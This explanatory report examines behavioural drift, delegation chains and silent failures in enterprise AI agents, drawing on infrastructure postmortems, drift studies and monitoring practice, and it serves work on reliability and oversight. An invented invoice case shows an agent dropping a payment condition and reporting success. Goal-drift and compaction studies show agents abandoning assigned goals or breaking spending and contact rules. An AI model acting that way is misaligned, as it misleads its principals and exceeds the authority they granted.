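# Behavioural drift, delegation between AI agents, and silent failures in enterprise AI systems

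## Enterprise AI agents and a worked case

An enterprise AI agent is a language model that a company runs in a loop with software tools so that it can take actions as well as write answers. It might look up an order, correct an accounting record or send a payment. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. Many companies started with single agents that each helped with one job, and some now let agents pass work to other agents, including those belonging to other companies.

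When ordinary software fails, a program often crashes or a user complains. An agent can fail while everything appears to work, and explanations of how this happens often use three concepts. Behavioural drift is a lasting change in how a system acts on comparable inputs that its operator did not intend. Delegation means one agent acts for another, so permission, meaning and responsibility have to pass along a chain. A silent failure is a wrong outcome that produces no signal reaching anyone able to act on it.

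### From language model to agent

A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. On its own, it takes in text and returns text. Its context window is the most text it can take in at one time. The model works only from the text in this window and what it learned in training, so a spending limit that is missing from the window does not affect what the model writes.

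Anthropic's engineering guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". Software called the harness runs this loop around the model. It first assembles the context: a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), descriptions of the available tools, and the user's request. The model then returns either an answer or a tool call, a short structured text that names a tool and supplies its inputs, such as a request to fetch a particular invoice. The model cannot open the accounting system itself, so the harness runs the matching program, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. This continues until the model returns a final answer or the harness reaches a limit on steps or cost. In *Towards an Agent Operating System*, IBM researchers Steinder and Franke (2026) point out that nobody knows the length, cost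 or path of a run in advance, because each step depends on the model's output at the previous step.

Every turn of the loop adds tokens to the context, and as the context grows, models recall information from it less accurately. Anthropic calls this effect "context rot". It happens partly because the model relates every token to every other, which makes n² pairs for n tokens, so doubling the text quadruples the relationships the model has to represent. Very long tasks also exceed the context window.

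Harness builders deal with this by giving the agent some form of memory. The agent may write notes to a file and load them later. The harness may also compact the conversation, in which case the model summarises everything so far and the run continues from the summary. Compaction discards information by design, and the guide warns that overly aggressive compaction can lose "subtle but critical context" whose importance only becomes clear later. It could plausibly lose a condition on a payment that was mentioned once at the start of a long task.

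Material that drops out of an agent's context can still be kept in a trace, the stored record of the agent's messages, tool calls and results. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a design that keeps this log outside both the harness and the context window, so that material removed by compaction remains recoverable. The same post illustrates how an agent's behaviour depends on both its model and its harness, so that a change to either can alter it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks too early as it neared its context limit, so engineers added resets to the harness. When they ran the same harness with Claude Opus 4.5, the habit was gone and the resets served no purpose.

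### Arrangements of several agents

An agent can also call another agent much as it calls a tool. In a handoff, one agent passes a task, with its instructions and context, to another, called a sub-agent. A delegation chain is the sequence from the first principal through each agent to the one that finally acts.

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a conceptual analysis for the Gradient Institute, an Australian research body, describes the common arrangements of agents. In the most orderly one, a central agent, the orchestrator, breaks a job into parts, assigns each to a specialised sub-agent and combines the results. Information is lost in both directions, because the sub-agents generally see only what the orchestrator passes to them and the orchestrator works from what they send back. According to Anthropic, a sub-agent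 can use tens of thousands of tokens on its part of the work and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens.

Other arrangements have no central agent. A group of peer agents may work on one shared problem by exchanging messages. Alternatively, each department may run its own long-lived agent, so that the HR agent contacts the IT and finance agents when a new employee needs an account and a salary. In the departmental version, no agent starts out knowing about all the others.

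Reid and colleagues confine their analysis to agents under one organisation's control. They note that agents of different organisations may lack a shared protocol and common oversight, and may have conflicting objectives. In a billing dispute, for example, a supplier's agent acts for the supplier, and nothing obliges it to uphold the buyer's conditions.

### How far companies have gone

According to Forrester's *The State Of Agentic AI In 2026*, which draws on the research firm's survey data and conversations with system architects, three-quarters of enterprise leaders report that they are adopting agents, but only a small minority have them in meaningful production beyond something close to a chatbot. Multi-agent systems at scale are rarer still. *How enterprises are building AI agents in 2026* (2025), a survey report from Anthropic, which sells the models behind such agents, shows wider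 use, with 57% of organisations deploying agents for multi-stage workflows and 16% for processes that cross several teams. The two sets of figures do not directly conflict, because a "multi-stage workflow" is a lower bar than Forrester's "meaningful production".

In at least some sectors, fewer companies let AI agents take actions than let them look up information. *Companies Trust AI’s Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026), a trade-press survey by PYMNTS, found that every wholesale firm it covered, 90% of retailers and 85% of construction firms restricted agents to looking things up.

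*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on how deployed agents work. It draws on interviews with 20 development teams and a survey of practitioners about 86 systems in production or pilot use. In 68% of the surveyed systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a human intervened, and 92.5% served people rather than other software. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams had built fixed workflows, in which developers set the sequence of tasks in advance. The researchers recruited largely through professional networks and events, and they present the results as qualitative evidence rather than estimates of prevalence. The data also date from April to November 2025, and models have since become able to work alone for much longer.

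### How a business watches its software

Companies already monitored their other systems, so they did not have to invent monitoring for AI agents. O'Reilly's *Monitoring distributed systems*, an extract from a book by Google engineers, defines monitoring as collecting and displaying real-time quantitative data about a system, such as query counts, error counts and processing times. A dashboard summarizes the most important of these measures, and an alert is a notification meant for a human to read.

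A web service answers each request with a status code, where 200 means success and codes such as 404 and 500 mean errors. Latency is the time a response takes. Uptime is the share of time a service is running. Google's *Embracing Risk* replaces uptime with the share of requests that succeed, because a worldwide service is nearly always at least partly running. Before release, developers also test the program by giving it known inputs and comparing its outputs with the expected ones.

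This division of labour makes sense for conventional programs. Code that adds up an invoice correctly on Monday will add up the same invoice correctly on Tuesday, so once tests have shown that the calculation is right, the main thing left to monitor is whether the service is running. The division doesn't work for agents, because the same input can lead to different actions on different runs, and because their inputs are open-ended prose that no test suite can list in full. The status code still shows only that a request went through. As Steinder and Franke put it, "HTTP 200 is not correctness evidence." They add that an agent's failure may appear far from its cause, as when an out-of-date memory record at step 3 leads to a visible failure at step 18.

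Newer tools made for language models record more, including prompts, responses, token counts and tool calls, and so produce the traces described above. *Agent Delivery Engineering Predictive Reliability Framework* (2026) argues that these tools leave the same gap as the older ones, because an operator can see a status of 200 in an older tool or a response of 256 tokens in a newer one and still not know whether the agent's current behaviour is reliable. This may understate the value of traces, which often contain the evidence, though somebody has to read them.

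Some agent errors trigger an alert. *Agent System Operations* (2026), a survey of the field, prints a log in which a refund agent's output fails to match the expected format and the system records an error for a missing field, the refund reason code. The software caught this omission because a developer had made the field compulsory. When an agent omits something from a sentence of free text, the output still matches the format, so the system records no such error.

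Evaluations, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule, come closest to testing whether an agent decided correctly. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes what the agent reports from the outcome, meaning the final state of the environment. If a flight-booking agent announces a booking, for example, the scoring rule should check whether the reservation exists in the database. Results vary between runs, so one pass is weak evidence that an agent is reliable. An agent that succeeds on 75% of independent attempts at a task has about a 42% chance (0.75³) of succeeding three times in a row, and about a 6% chance of succeeding ten times in a row. The larger limitation is that evaluations of this kind cover only the tasks somebody thought to write down, usually before real users are involved.

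*Measuring Agents in Production* found that 15 of the 20 teams interviewed had no benchmark set, and that 74% of the survey respondents who described their evaluation methods relied on people to check outputs. Outside programming, teams rarely had a fast, automatic way to tell whether an output was correct. One team, whose agent handles insurance approvals, learned of mistakes only when they later caused financial losses or delays for patients. In a smaller survey of 27 AI product companies, *AlphaEval* (2026) found that 25.9% had no explicit evaluation criteria and 63% had low confidence that a model update improved their product.

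### An invented case: the disputed invoice

The following case is invented. It is more automated than most of the deployments above, since an agent in it can make payments without a person's approval, but its setting is ordinary. *Finance Leaders Are Ready to Increase AI, But Most Aren't Ready* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports a survey in which 67% of finance teams already used some form of AI in accounts payable, the function that pays suppliers, while 39% had built the operating model to do so at scale.

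A supplier has billed a company $5,600 for replacement parts. The company disputes the invoice because its warehouse has no record of the parts arriving. A finance manager tells an assistant agent to settle the dispute for up to $5,000, but only if a delivery note exists. There is no delivery note, and it is not known whether the parts arrived.

| Step | What happens | What the monitoring shows |
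|---|---|---|
| 1 | The manager gives the assistant agent the instruction, with the limit and the condition. | Status 200 |
| 2 | The assistant agent fills in a handoff form for a reconciliation agent. The form has fields for the supplier, the invoice number and the maximum amount, plus a line of free text. The free text reads "settle the dispute" and omits the delivery note. | Valid form, no missing fields |
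| 3 | The reconciliation agent exchanges messages with the supplier's agent, which asserts that the parts arrived and offers to accept $4,800. | Normal latency |
| 4 | The reconciliation agent calls the payment tool. The tool checks the amount against the limit and the supplier against an approved list, and pays $4,800. | Successful payment |
| 5 | The assistant agent reports to the manager that it has settled the dispute for $4,800, within the limit. | Task complete |

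Delegation enters at step 2. The manager granted a power to pay, limited by an amount and a condition. The amount had its own field and reached the reconciliation agent intact, but the condition depended on a line of prose and did not. The reconciliation agent then followed the instructions it had received, and the supplier's agent, which was never part of the manager's delegation chain, had no reason to mention a delivery note.

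A single run cannot reveal drift. Suppose that three weeks earlier the company had switched the assistant agent to a newer model. The old model nearly always copied a manager's conditions into the free-text line, but the new one writes shorter summaries and often leaves the conditions out, which nobody intended. Runs vary so much that, without this history, the omission in step 2 could equally be a one-off. Only comparing similar handoffs from before and after the switch could show whether it was drift.

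The whole sequence triggers no alert. Each indicator in the right-hand column is accurate about what it measures, but none measures whether a delivery note existed. The assistant agent passed the company's settlement evaluation the night before, but every test task in that evaluation has a delivery note on file. The manager receives a confirmation that mentions the limit and reads as though the instruction had been carried out. The stored traces contain both the full instruction and the shortened handoff, and anyone who compared them would find the missing condition within a minute, but without an alert nobody has a reason to look.

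## What behavioural drift is, and how changes around a model cause it

Behavioural drift is a lasting change in how a system acts on comparable inputs, measured against a stated baseline and not intended by its operator. The omission in the invoice case was drift only if it met every part of this definition.

"System" means the model and its harness. "Operator" means the company that runs the agent, which is usually not the company that trained the model. "Lasting" can describe a temporary change. For example, a fault that spoils one request in a hundred for a month, until an engineer repairs it, produces drift for that month.

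### Data drift, concept drift and random variation

Machine-learning researchers used the word "drift" long before language models, mostly for changes in the world. *Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis* (2021) separates a change in P(x), the mix of inputs x that arrive, from a change in P(y|x), the right answer y to a given input. Practitioners usually call the first data drift, as when the company starts buying abroad and disputes begin to arrive in Portuguese. They usually call the second concept drift, as when a new tax rule means that the same invoice needs a different accounting entry. Usage is not settled, and *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a review of the field, applies "concept drift" to both.

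Behavioural drift is a change in another quantity, P(a|x), the probability that the system takes action a when it receives input x. This probability and the world can each change without the other changing.

Data drift is easy to mistake for behavioural drift. Suppose the share of handoffs with a missing condition doubles in December. The agent may have changed, or managers may write longer instructions at year end and the agent has always lost conditions from long ones. Giving the old and new versions of the agent the same stored instructions would distinguish the two explanations, which is why the definition requires comparable inputs.

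Random variation is harder to exclude. Models normally choose each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At temperature 0, a model should always pick the most likely token, but outputs still vary because servers process requests in batches with other people's requests and on different chips, both of which slightly alter the arithmetic. In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) repeated identical prompts at temperature 0 and divided the number of distinct outputs by the number of runs, getting 0.24 for gpt-4o-mini and 0.09 for a small Llama model. Her measure counts any change of wording, including harmless paraphrase. She calls this variability "baseline behavioural drift", but it is better understood as noise that has to be distinguished from actual drift, since nothing has changed from one period to the next.

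*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports that the score from a single run of an agent benchmark varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run, even though nothing had changed between runs. A company that tests its agent once before an update and once after could easily see a four-point drop from random variation alone.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, asks what to make of a study in which a model's rate of misbehaviour rises from 0.4% to 0.9%. His answer is that nobody can tell without a null test, in which the same unchanged model is compared with itself. Only a difference clearly larger than the null test's is evidence of drift. A stated baseline therefore needs two parts, the earlier behaviour and how much that behaviour already varied. (The statistical tests themselves belong with the methods of detection.)

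### Three hard cases

If the company decides in June that a delivery note must carry a signature, and nobody tells the agent, it will go on accepting unsigned notes. Its payments will be wrong because the right answer has changed, but the agent has not drifted, since it treats each invoice exactly as it did in May. *Understanding Continual Learning Settings* has a fairly close term for this, "criterion drift", where the data stay the same and the learning criterion changes. The distinction matters in practice because the repair is to update the agent's instructions, and an engineer who looked for a change in the model would find nothing.

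A more contentious case is a new model that is better on average but worse at one company's task. This appears to be the normal result of an update. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) tested six pairs of older and newer open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). Average accuracy rose by 4 to 29 percentage points in every pair, but the new models still failed on some questions that their predecessors had answered correctly. The researchers call these failures negative flips. In five of the pairs, the old model solved between 43 and 125 problems from one programming set, and the new model failed on 10 to 17 of those.

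In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked each model 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times each, so that one unlucky answer would not count as a change. Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 points higher than Llama 3. Most questions showed no reliable change, and on over half of them the models were already at the floor or ceiling. Among the questions that could show a change, 34% improved and 28% got worse. The losses clustered by subject. Llama got worse at physics, and Qwen 3 did worse than Qwen 2.5 in law despite gaining 2.8 points overall. A law firm that upgraded Qwen because of the higher average could have ended up with a worse assistant. Asking each question only once missed 42% of the reliable changes and wrongly flagged 25% of the unchanged questions. Sheng and Lu's counts rest on one answer per question, so they probably contain errors in both directions.

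Whether this counts as drift depends on whose intention matters. The provider's update did what the provider intended. The law firm, which is the operator under the definition above, chose the update but did not choose worse performance on legal work, so for the firm it is drift. A claim of drift must therefore name a task as well as a baseline. Both studies used exam-style questions and mostly small models, and neither tested agents with tools. They establish that averages hide losses, but not how often these losses occur in enterprise agents.

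The last case is an agent that has ignored delivery notes since launch. This is a defect, not drift, however late the company finds out. The two are easily confused because a defect that people first notice in month six feels like a decline that began then. The only protection is to keep traces from the first weeks.

### September 2025: three infrastructure bugs

The best-documented cause of drift is a change around the model, either in the servers that run it or in the harness. Most of the detail comes from two postmortems (engineering accounts of a failure) that Anthropic wrote about its own service. Outsiders cannot check the traffic figures, but the postmortems give dates and mechanisms that few other sources offer.

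| Fault | Active | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | 5 August to 4 September 2025; fix on most platforms by 16 September | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Corrupted output | 25 August to 2 September 2025 | Sonnet 4; Opus 4 and 4.1 until 28 August |
| Faulty token selection | 25 or 26 August to 12 September 2025 | Haiku 3.5; possibly some Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 requests |
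| Lower reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April 2026 | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, for users who kept the default |
| Repeated erasure of reasoning | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, in sessions left idle for over an hour |
| Length limit in the prompt | 16 to 20 April 2026 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes the 2025 faults. From 5 August, a routing error sent a few ordinary requests to servers being prepared for a context window of one million tokens, and those requests got worse answers. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests over servers, greatly increased the number of misrouted requests, and the worst hour came two days later. In all, about 30% of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

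Routing was also "sticky", so a user whose first request was misrouted was likely to have follow-ups misrouted too. Some people therefore had persistently poor service while their colleagues noticed no problem. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service but stayed below 0.0004% of requests on Google's, so two companies using the same model in the same week could have had quite different experiences.

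The corrupted output came from a misconfiguration on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that did not belong in the answer. Users who asked a question in English might see Thai characters in the middle of the reply, and code written by the model might contain obvious syntax errors.

The token-selection fault involved a fast approximate method that Anthropic's servers used to find the most probable candidates for each token. In December 2024, engineers had added a workaround for a related problem, in which the most probable token sometimes disappeared from the candidates. In August they rewrote the code and removed the workaround, because they believed they had fixed the root cause. But the workaround had also been masking a bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. Without it, the approximate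 method sometimes returned completely wrong candidates, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The bug could even appear or disappear depending on whether an engineer had debugging tools switched on.

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback until late that month, when it opened an investigation. Its evaluations had not detected the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still completes the task. Privacy controls limited which conversations engineers could read. The three faults overlapped and produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the deterioration looked random. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected the increase to the load-balancing change, because such changes were routine.

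### April 2026: three changes to the harness

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes faults caused by changes made entirely outside the model. The changes affected Claude Code, a related product called Cowork, and the Agent SDK, a toolkit other companies use to build their own agents. Requests sent directly to the API, the interface through which other software calls the model, were unaffected.

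The earliest change was deliberate. Claude has a setting that controls how long it reasons before acting. At "high" it sometimes reasoned for so long that the screen appeared frozen, so on 4 March Anthropic lowered the default to "medium". In its tests, this had made Claude slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks. Anthropic explained the change in a notice inside the product, but users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. The company made the setting more visible, but most people kept the default. On 7 April it reversed the change, which it now describes as the wrong tradeoff.

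This change fits the definition of drift only from the customer's side. Anthropic intended it and had measured its drawbacks, but a company whose agent ran on the default setting had not asked for it and might have missed the notice if nobody was watching the screen. An experiment by Kaplan gives some reason to treat reasoning settings with care. Kaplan fine-tuned (further trained) a small open model on medical advice containing varying shares of harmful answers. With reasoning on, the model behaved like one trained only on correct advice until more than three-quarters of the answers were harmful. With reasoning off, its behaviour grew steadily worse as the harmful share rose. The experiment is more extreme than Anthropic's change, since Kaplan corrupted the model on purpose and turned reasoning off completely, but it shows that an operator who adjusts a setting for speed may also expose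 behaviour that earlier tests did not reveal.

The caching bug is a purer example of drift. The harness normally keeps Claude's earlier reasoning in the conversation so the model can see why it made its previous edits. On 26 March Anthropic released a change meant to save money and time when someone returned to a session after more than an hour. The harness was supposed to clear the old reasoning once, but it did so on every later turn, keeping only the most recent block. If the user sent a message while Claude was partway through using a tool, even the reasoning for the current job disappeared. The agent kept working with less and less record of its reasons, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools.

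The bug got past human and automated code review, several kinds of test and Anthropic's own use of the product. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce inside the company, and finding the cause took more than a week. Anthropic describes stale sessions as a corner case. Willison (2026), an independent developer, responded to the postmortem in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. He had 11 such sessions open on his machine and estimated that he did more of his prompting in old sessions than in new ones. He is one heavy user, but his habits suggest why customers ran into the bug so readily when the company's tests did not catch it.

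On 16 April Anthropic added a line to the system prompt limiting the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more. The company had tested the line for several weeks, and the evaluations it chose had shown no loss. During the investigation that followed, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One of these showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* found differences of that size between single runs of an unchanged agent, so a team that ran that evaluation only once might still have missed the drop.

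Customers again noticed the problems before the company's tests detected them. Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March, but at first it could not distinguish them from normal variation or reproduce the problems. Each change affected different users on a different schedule, so the combined effect again looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. In its postmortem, Anthropic credits users who sent specific, reproducible examples with making the diagnosis possible. It does not say what share of traffic any of the three changes affected.

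InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* adds outside evidence from Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that the agent had moved from researching before it edited towards editing straight away. A study of drift should look for this kind of change in conduct, but an audit of past sessions cannot by itself show which of the overlapping changes caused it. InfoQ also states that Anthropic's evaluations caught none of the three problems. That is not quite right, because the tests did show a small loss for the reasoning default, and the company misjudged how much users would mind.

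Most of the people who complained were programmers watching an agent work. One Reddit user quoted by InfoQ said that in automated pipelines such drops stay "silent until 3 tasks downstream". In the invoice case, nobody reads the handoffs between the agents, so the same kind of fault could have continued for weeks without a complaint.

### Unannounced changes at other providers

Anthropic published its faults, but other companies' services change too. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a particular model) every hour for more than four months. They sent the letter "x", asked for one token in reply, and recorded the model's probabilities for the most likely tokens. These probabilities always fluctuate a little, so the researchers counted only large, abrupt shifts.

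The study found 37 suspected changes at seven of the ten providers. Thirty-four involved open-weight models, whose users might have expected stability because the published parameters do not change. It found none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When asked, the hosting companies Lambda and Nebius would not discuss the details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. The method measures how often the conditions for drift arise. It can detect that something changed, but not whether the change was in the model, the software or the hardware, or whether it made any customer's agent act differently.

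Larger changes in behaviour do occur while a model's name stays the same. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares two tests of ChatGPT-5 through the same API name. In August 2025 the model showed roughly ten times as many negative behaviours as positive ones in the test conversations, and in October the ratio was roughly reversed. Another team produced the August results, but GPT-4o scored about the same both times, which makes a difference in procedure a less likely explanation. The change was an improvement, and OpenAI may well have intended it, but a company whose product depended on the August behaviour would still have had an outdated baseline.

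Many providers offer model versions that they promise not to change, and using one removes some of this risk. Using one would not have helped with either of Anthropic's episodes, because the servers or the harness changed while the model version stayed the same.

### Two older studies

Discussions of AI drift still rely on two studies that predate today's agents. In one of them, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the same tasks to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In their best-known result, GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime from composite numbers fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. Zou told Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it was very difficult to say in general whether either model had become better or worse, although some headlines had announced that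 ChatGPT was getting stupider.

The first version of the study used only prime numbers. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor added 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". They argued that neither version could do the task and that only the habit of guessing had changed. Chen and colleagues then added 500 composites of their own, which produced the figures above. Their results don't fully fit this explanation, since the March version scored 84% and a model that always guessed "prime" would score 50% on a balanced set. The gap is probably due to the choice of numbers, because Narayanan and Kapoor excluded any number with a factor below 30, whereas Chen and colleagues drew from all composites in their range, more than half of which are even and so easy to recognise.

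The critics are still right on their broader point that a change in behaviour need not be a loss of ability. In the study's programming test of 50 problems, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran as submitted fell from 52% to 10%, because the June version wrapped its code in formatting marks. After Chen and colleagues removed the marks, 70% of the June version's answers passed the tests, compared with 52% of the earlier version's. The model had become better at programming but worse at following the instruction to return only code, so a company that fed its output straight into other software would have seen most of it fail. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that this kind of drift makes it hard to build reliable products.

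The study also ran each version twice to measure how much its answers varied without an update. GPT-3.5 changed 2.8% and 7.0% of its answers to an opinion survey in these repeat runs, compared with 27% between the March and June versions. The change was real, but OpenAI openly offered the two as different, dated versions, so the result is evidence about the side effects of updates and provides little evidence about secret alterations. Some developers objected more to the secrecy. Willison (2023), in *Study claims ChatGPT is losing capability, but some experts aren't convinced*, doubted the decline and objected instead to a platform that changed every few months without documentation.

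The other study, *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022), is the source of a claim that 91% of AI models degrade over time. Writers often credit the claim to MIT, one of the researchers' four institutions, and apply it to language-model agents. The study tested four standard types of predictive model, such as linear regression and random forests, but no language models. It used 32 datasets covering Basel's weather, delays at 15 American airports, waiting times at four hospital clinics and the prices of 11 shares. Of the 128 combinations of model type and dataset, 91% showed degradation.

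Vela and colleagues simulated 20,000 deployments for each combination. In each one, they trained a model on one year of data, left it unchanged, and divided its squared error at a later date by its squared error at the time of training, so a ratio of 2 would mean that the squared error had doubled. Some models performed steadily for years, while others worked well for a year and then failed abruptly. Two models trained on the same data could degrade quite differently, so they argue that this "aging" is distinct from concept drift and depends on the model as well as the data.

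The 91% figure does not measure behavioural drift. A trained regression model always returns the same prediction for the same input. Its error grew because later inputs, or the outcomes that went with them, no longer resembled the year of data it was trained on.

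## Whether an unchanged agent drifts as it runs

The causes of drift described so far all involve a change somebody made, such as a server fault or a new line in a system prompt. A stronger claim, also common, is that an agent decays with use even when nobody alters its model or harness.

A model's parameters stay fixed after training, however many requests it answers. If an otherwise unchanged agent starts to act differently, the cause must be the text the harness gives the model. The context grows during a session, and stored memory can grow from one session to the next. Both are part of the system, so a lasting change in behaviour that they cause counts as drift.

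Long tasks also fail more often than short ones even without drift, because the chances of success at each step multiply. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has only about a 50% chance of completing 69 independent steps without an error, even though it is as reliable at the last step as at the first. Evidence of decay therefore has to show that the error rate per step rises as the task goes on.

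### Rath's simulation

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) gives the most specific figures on decay, which it divides into three types. In semantic drift, outputs move away from the original intent while still looking well formed, as when a financial agent's reports gradually stress opportunities over risks. Coordination drift is a breakdown in how agents work together, such as a router sending too much work to a few sub-agents. Rath uses "behavioral drift" more narrowly than this report does, to mean new, unplanned strategies, as when a compliance agent starts keeping intermediate results in the chat history instead of its memory tool.

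Rath also proposes an Agent Stability Index, which combines twelve measures into a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfectly stable. The measures fall into four groups of three, and the index is a weighted sum of the group averages.

| Group | Weight | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Response consistency | 0.30 | Similarity of outputs for equivalent inputs; stability of reasoning steps; match between confidence and accuracy |
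| Tool usage | 0.25 | Choice of tools; order of tool calls; values supplied to tools |
| Coordination between agents | 0.25 | Rate of agreement; messages needed per handoff; adherence to roles |
| Behavioural boundaries | 0.20 | Variation in output length; new kinds of error; rate of human intervention |

Only the output-similarity measure is explicitly limited to equivalent inputs, so the agent's score could also fall when data drift correctly leads it to use different tools.

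Rath applied the index to 847 workflows: 412 in enterprise automation, 289 in financial analysis and 146 in compliance. Each ran for 5 to 1,847 interactions, and the first 20 served as the baseline. Task success was 87.3% in stable systems and 50.6% in drifted ones, a relative fall of 42%. Human interventions rose from 0.31 to 0.98 per task. Detectable drift began after a median of 73 interactions.

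Rath simulated all of these workflows, modelling the "behavioral characteristics" of GPT-4 and two Claude models. The simulation's parameters determined which answers were correct. Those parameters are available only on request, so readers of the paper cannot tell how much of the decline was built into the simulation as an assumption.

The paper also uses several thresholds for drift. Drift is "detectable" when the index is below 0.85, three consecutive windows below 0.75 trigger an alarm, and the performance comparison counts systems as drifted below 0.70. It compares those systems only with systems above 0.85, and leaving out everything in between widens the performance gap. The comparison is also partly circular, because human interventions lower the index and are then counted as a consequence of a low index.

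Others have repeated these figures as field measurements, and the paper's wording makes the mistake easy. Its tables use the words "projected" and "simulation", but its limitations section describes the data as coming from "enterprise applications in financial services" and mentions observation windows of 18 months. The percentages are not evidence about how often real agents decay, though the index is a reasonable list of things to monitor.

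### Long contexts and imitation

Experiments on real models give better evidence about the proposed mechanisms. The simplest is that early instructions lose influence as the context grows. A model's attention mechanism divides a fixed total of weight among the tokens before it, so the system prompt's share can shrink as more text is added. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites Li and colleagues (2024), who found significant departures from instructions within eight rounds of conversation and suggested this explanation. *Slipstream* (2026) cites accuracy losses of 13.9% to 85% from context rot, the decline in performance as the context grows, even when all the relevant information was still in the context.

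An agent can also drift by imitating its own mistakes, because models learn to continue text in a likely way and a history full of mistakes is likely to continue with more. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, separated this from the effect of length. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. Nearly all the models were almost perfect at the first step, but even the best in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without an error. Accuracy on individual turns also fell, so the failures weren't only the result of a constant error rate adding up over more turns.

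The researchers then rewrote the models' earlier answers. Even when all of those answers were correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, which suggests that length alone reduces accuracy. Accuracy fell further as the researchers inserted more errors, so the models also seem to imitate their earlier mistakes. Larger models were no less prone to this, but earlier mistakes did not affect models that reasoned before answering. The difficulty of each step also matters. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), models reliably kept a simple counter that rose by one at each step, whereas models had failed to keep Sinha's running total.

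Related work tests goal drift, in which an agent moves away from its assigned goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had agents manage a simulated share portfolio. They told each agent either to maximise profit or to minimise carbon emissions, then sent it news and emails that favoured the other goal. When a plain prompt set profit as the goal, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1. A more emphatic prompt nearly eliminated the drift.

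In a harder version, the agent had to pursue the opposite goal for a while and then switch back. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, some over 90,000 tokens long. In the hardest conditions, though, it was slightly slow to sell shares it no longer needed.

To find the cause, Arike and colleagues then replaced the first phase with meaningless padding of the same length, and most of the drift disappeared. When they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of such replies. This suggests that imitation matters more than distance from the instructions, though most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

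*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo et al., 2026) repeated the trading test with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed almost no drift over 30 steps. The researchers then gave these models the transcript of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted and asked them to continue. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting, and only GPT-5.1 reliably returned to the original goal across the trading tests. If a company switches to a better model halfway through a long task, the new model may therefore pick up some of the old model's habits from the transcript.

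Both trading studies deliberately put agents under pressure, so they mostly measure how well agents resist persuasion and precedent. An agent that nobody is trying to persuade may well drift less.

### Rules lost in summaries

The summaries made during compaction can change behaviour more abruptly. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave seven models a rule, such as a ban on emailing outsiders or a $100 spending limit. After the models had done a long stretch of other work, Chen asked them to do what the rule prohibited. No model broke the rule while it was still in context. After one compaction, they broke it in 30% of cases, with rates ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. Models that were never given a rule took the prohibited action in 47% of cases.

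Chen also edited summaries by hand. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60% of cases when the summary omitted the rule and in none when Chen put it back. This is strong evidence that the omission caused the violations. The model that wrote the summary mattered more than the model that acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke rules 7% of the time when it worked from its own summaries and 53% of the time when it worked from DeepSeek's.

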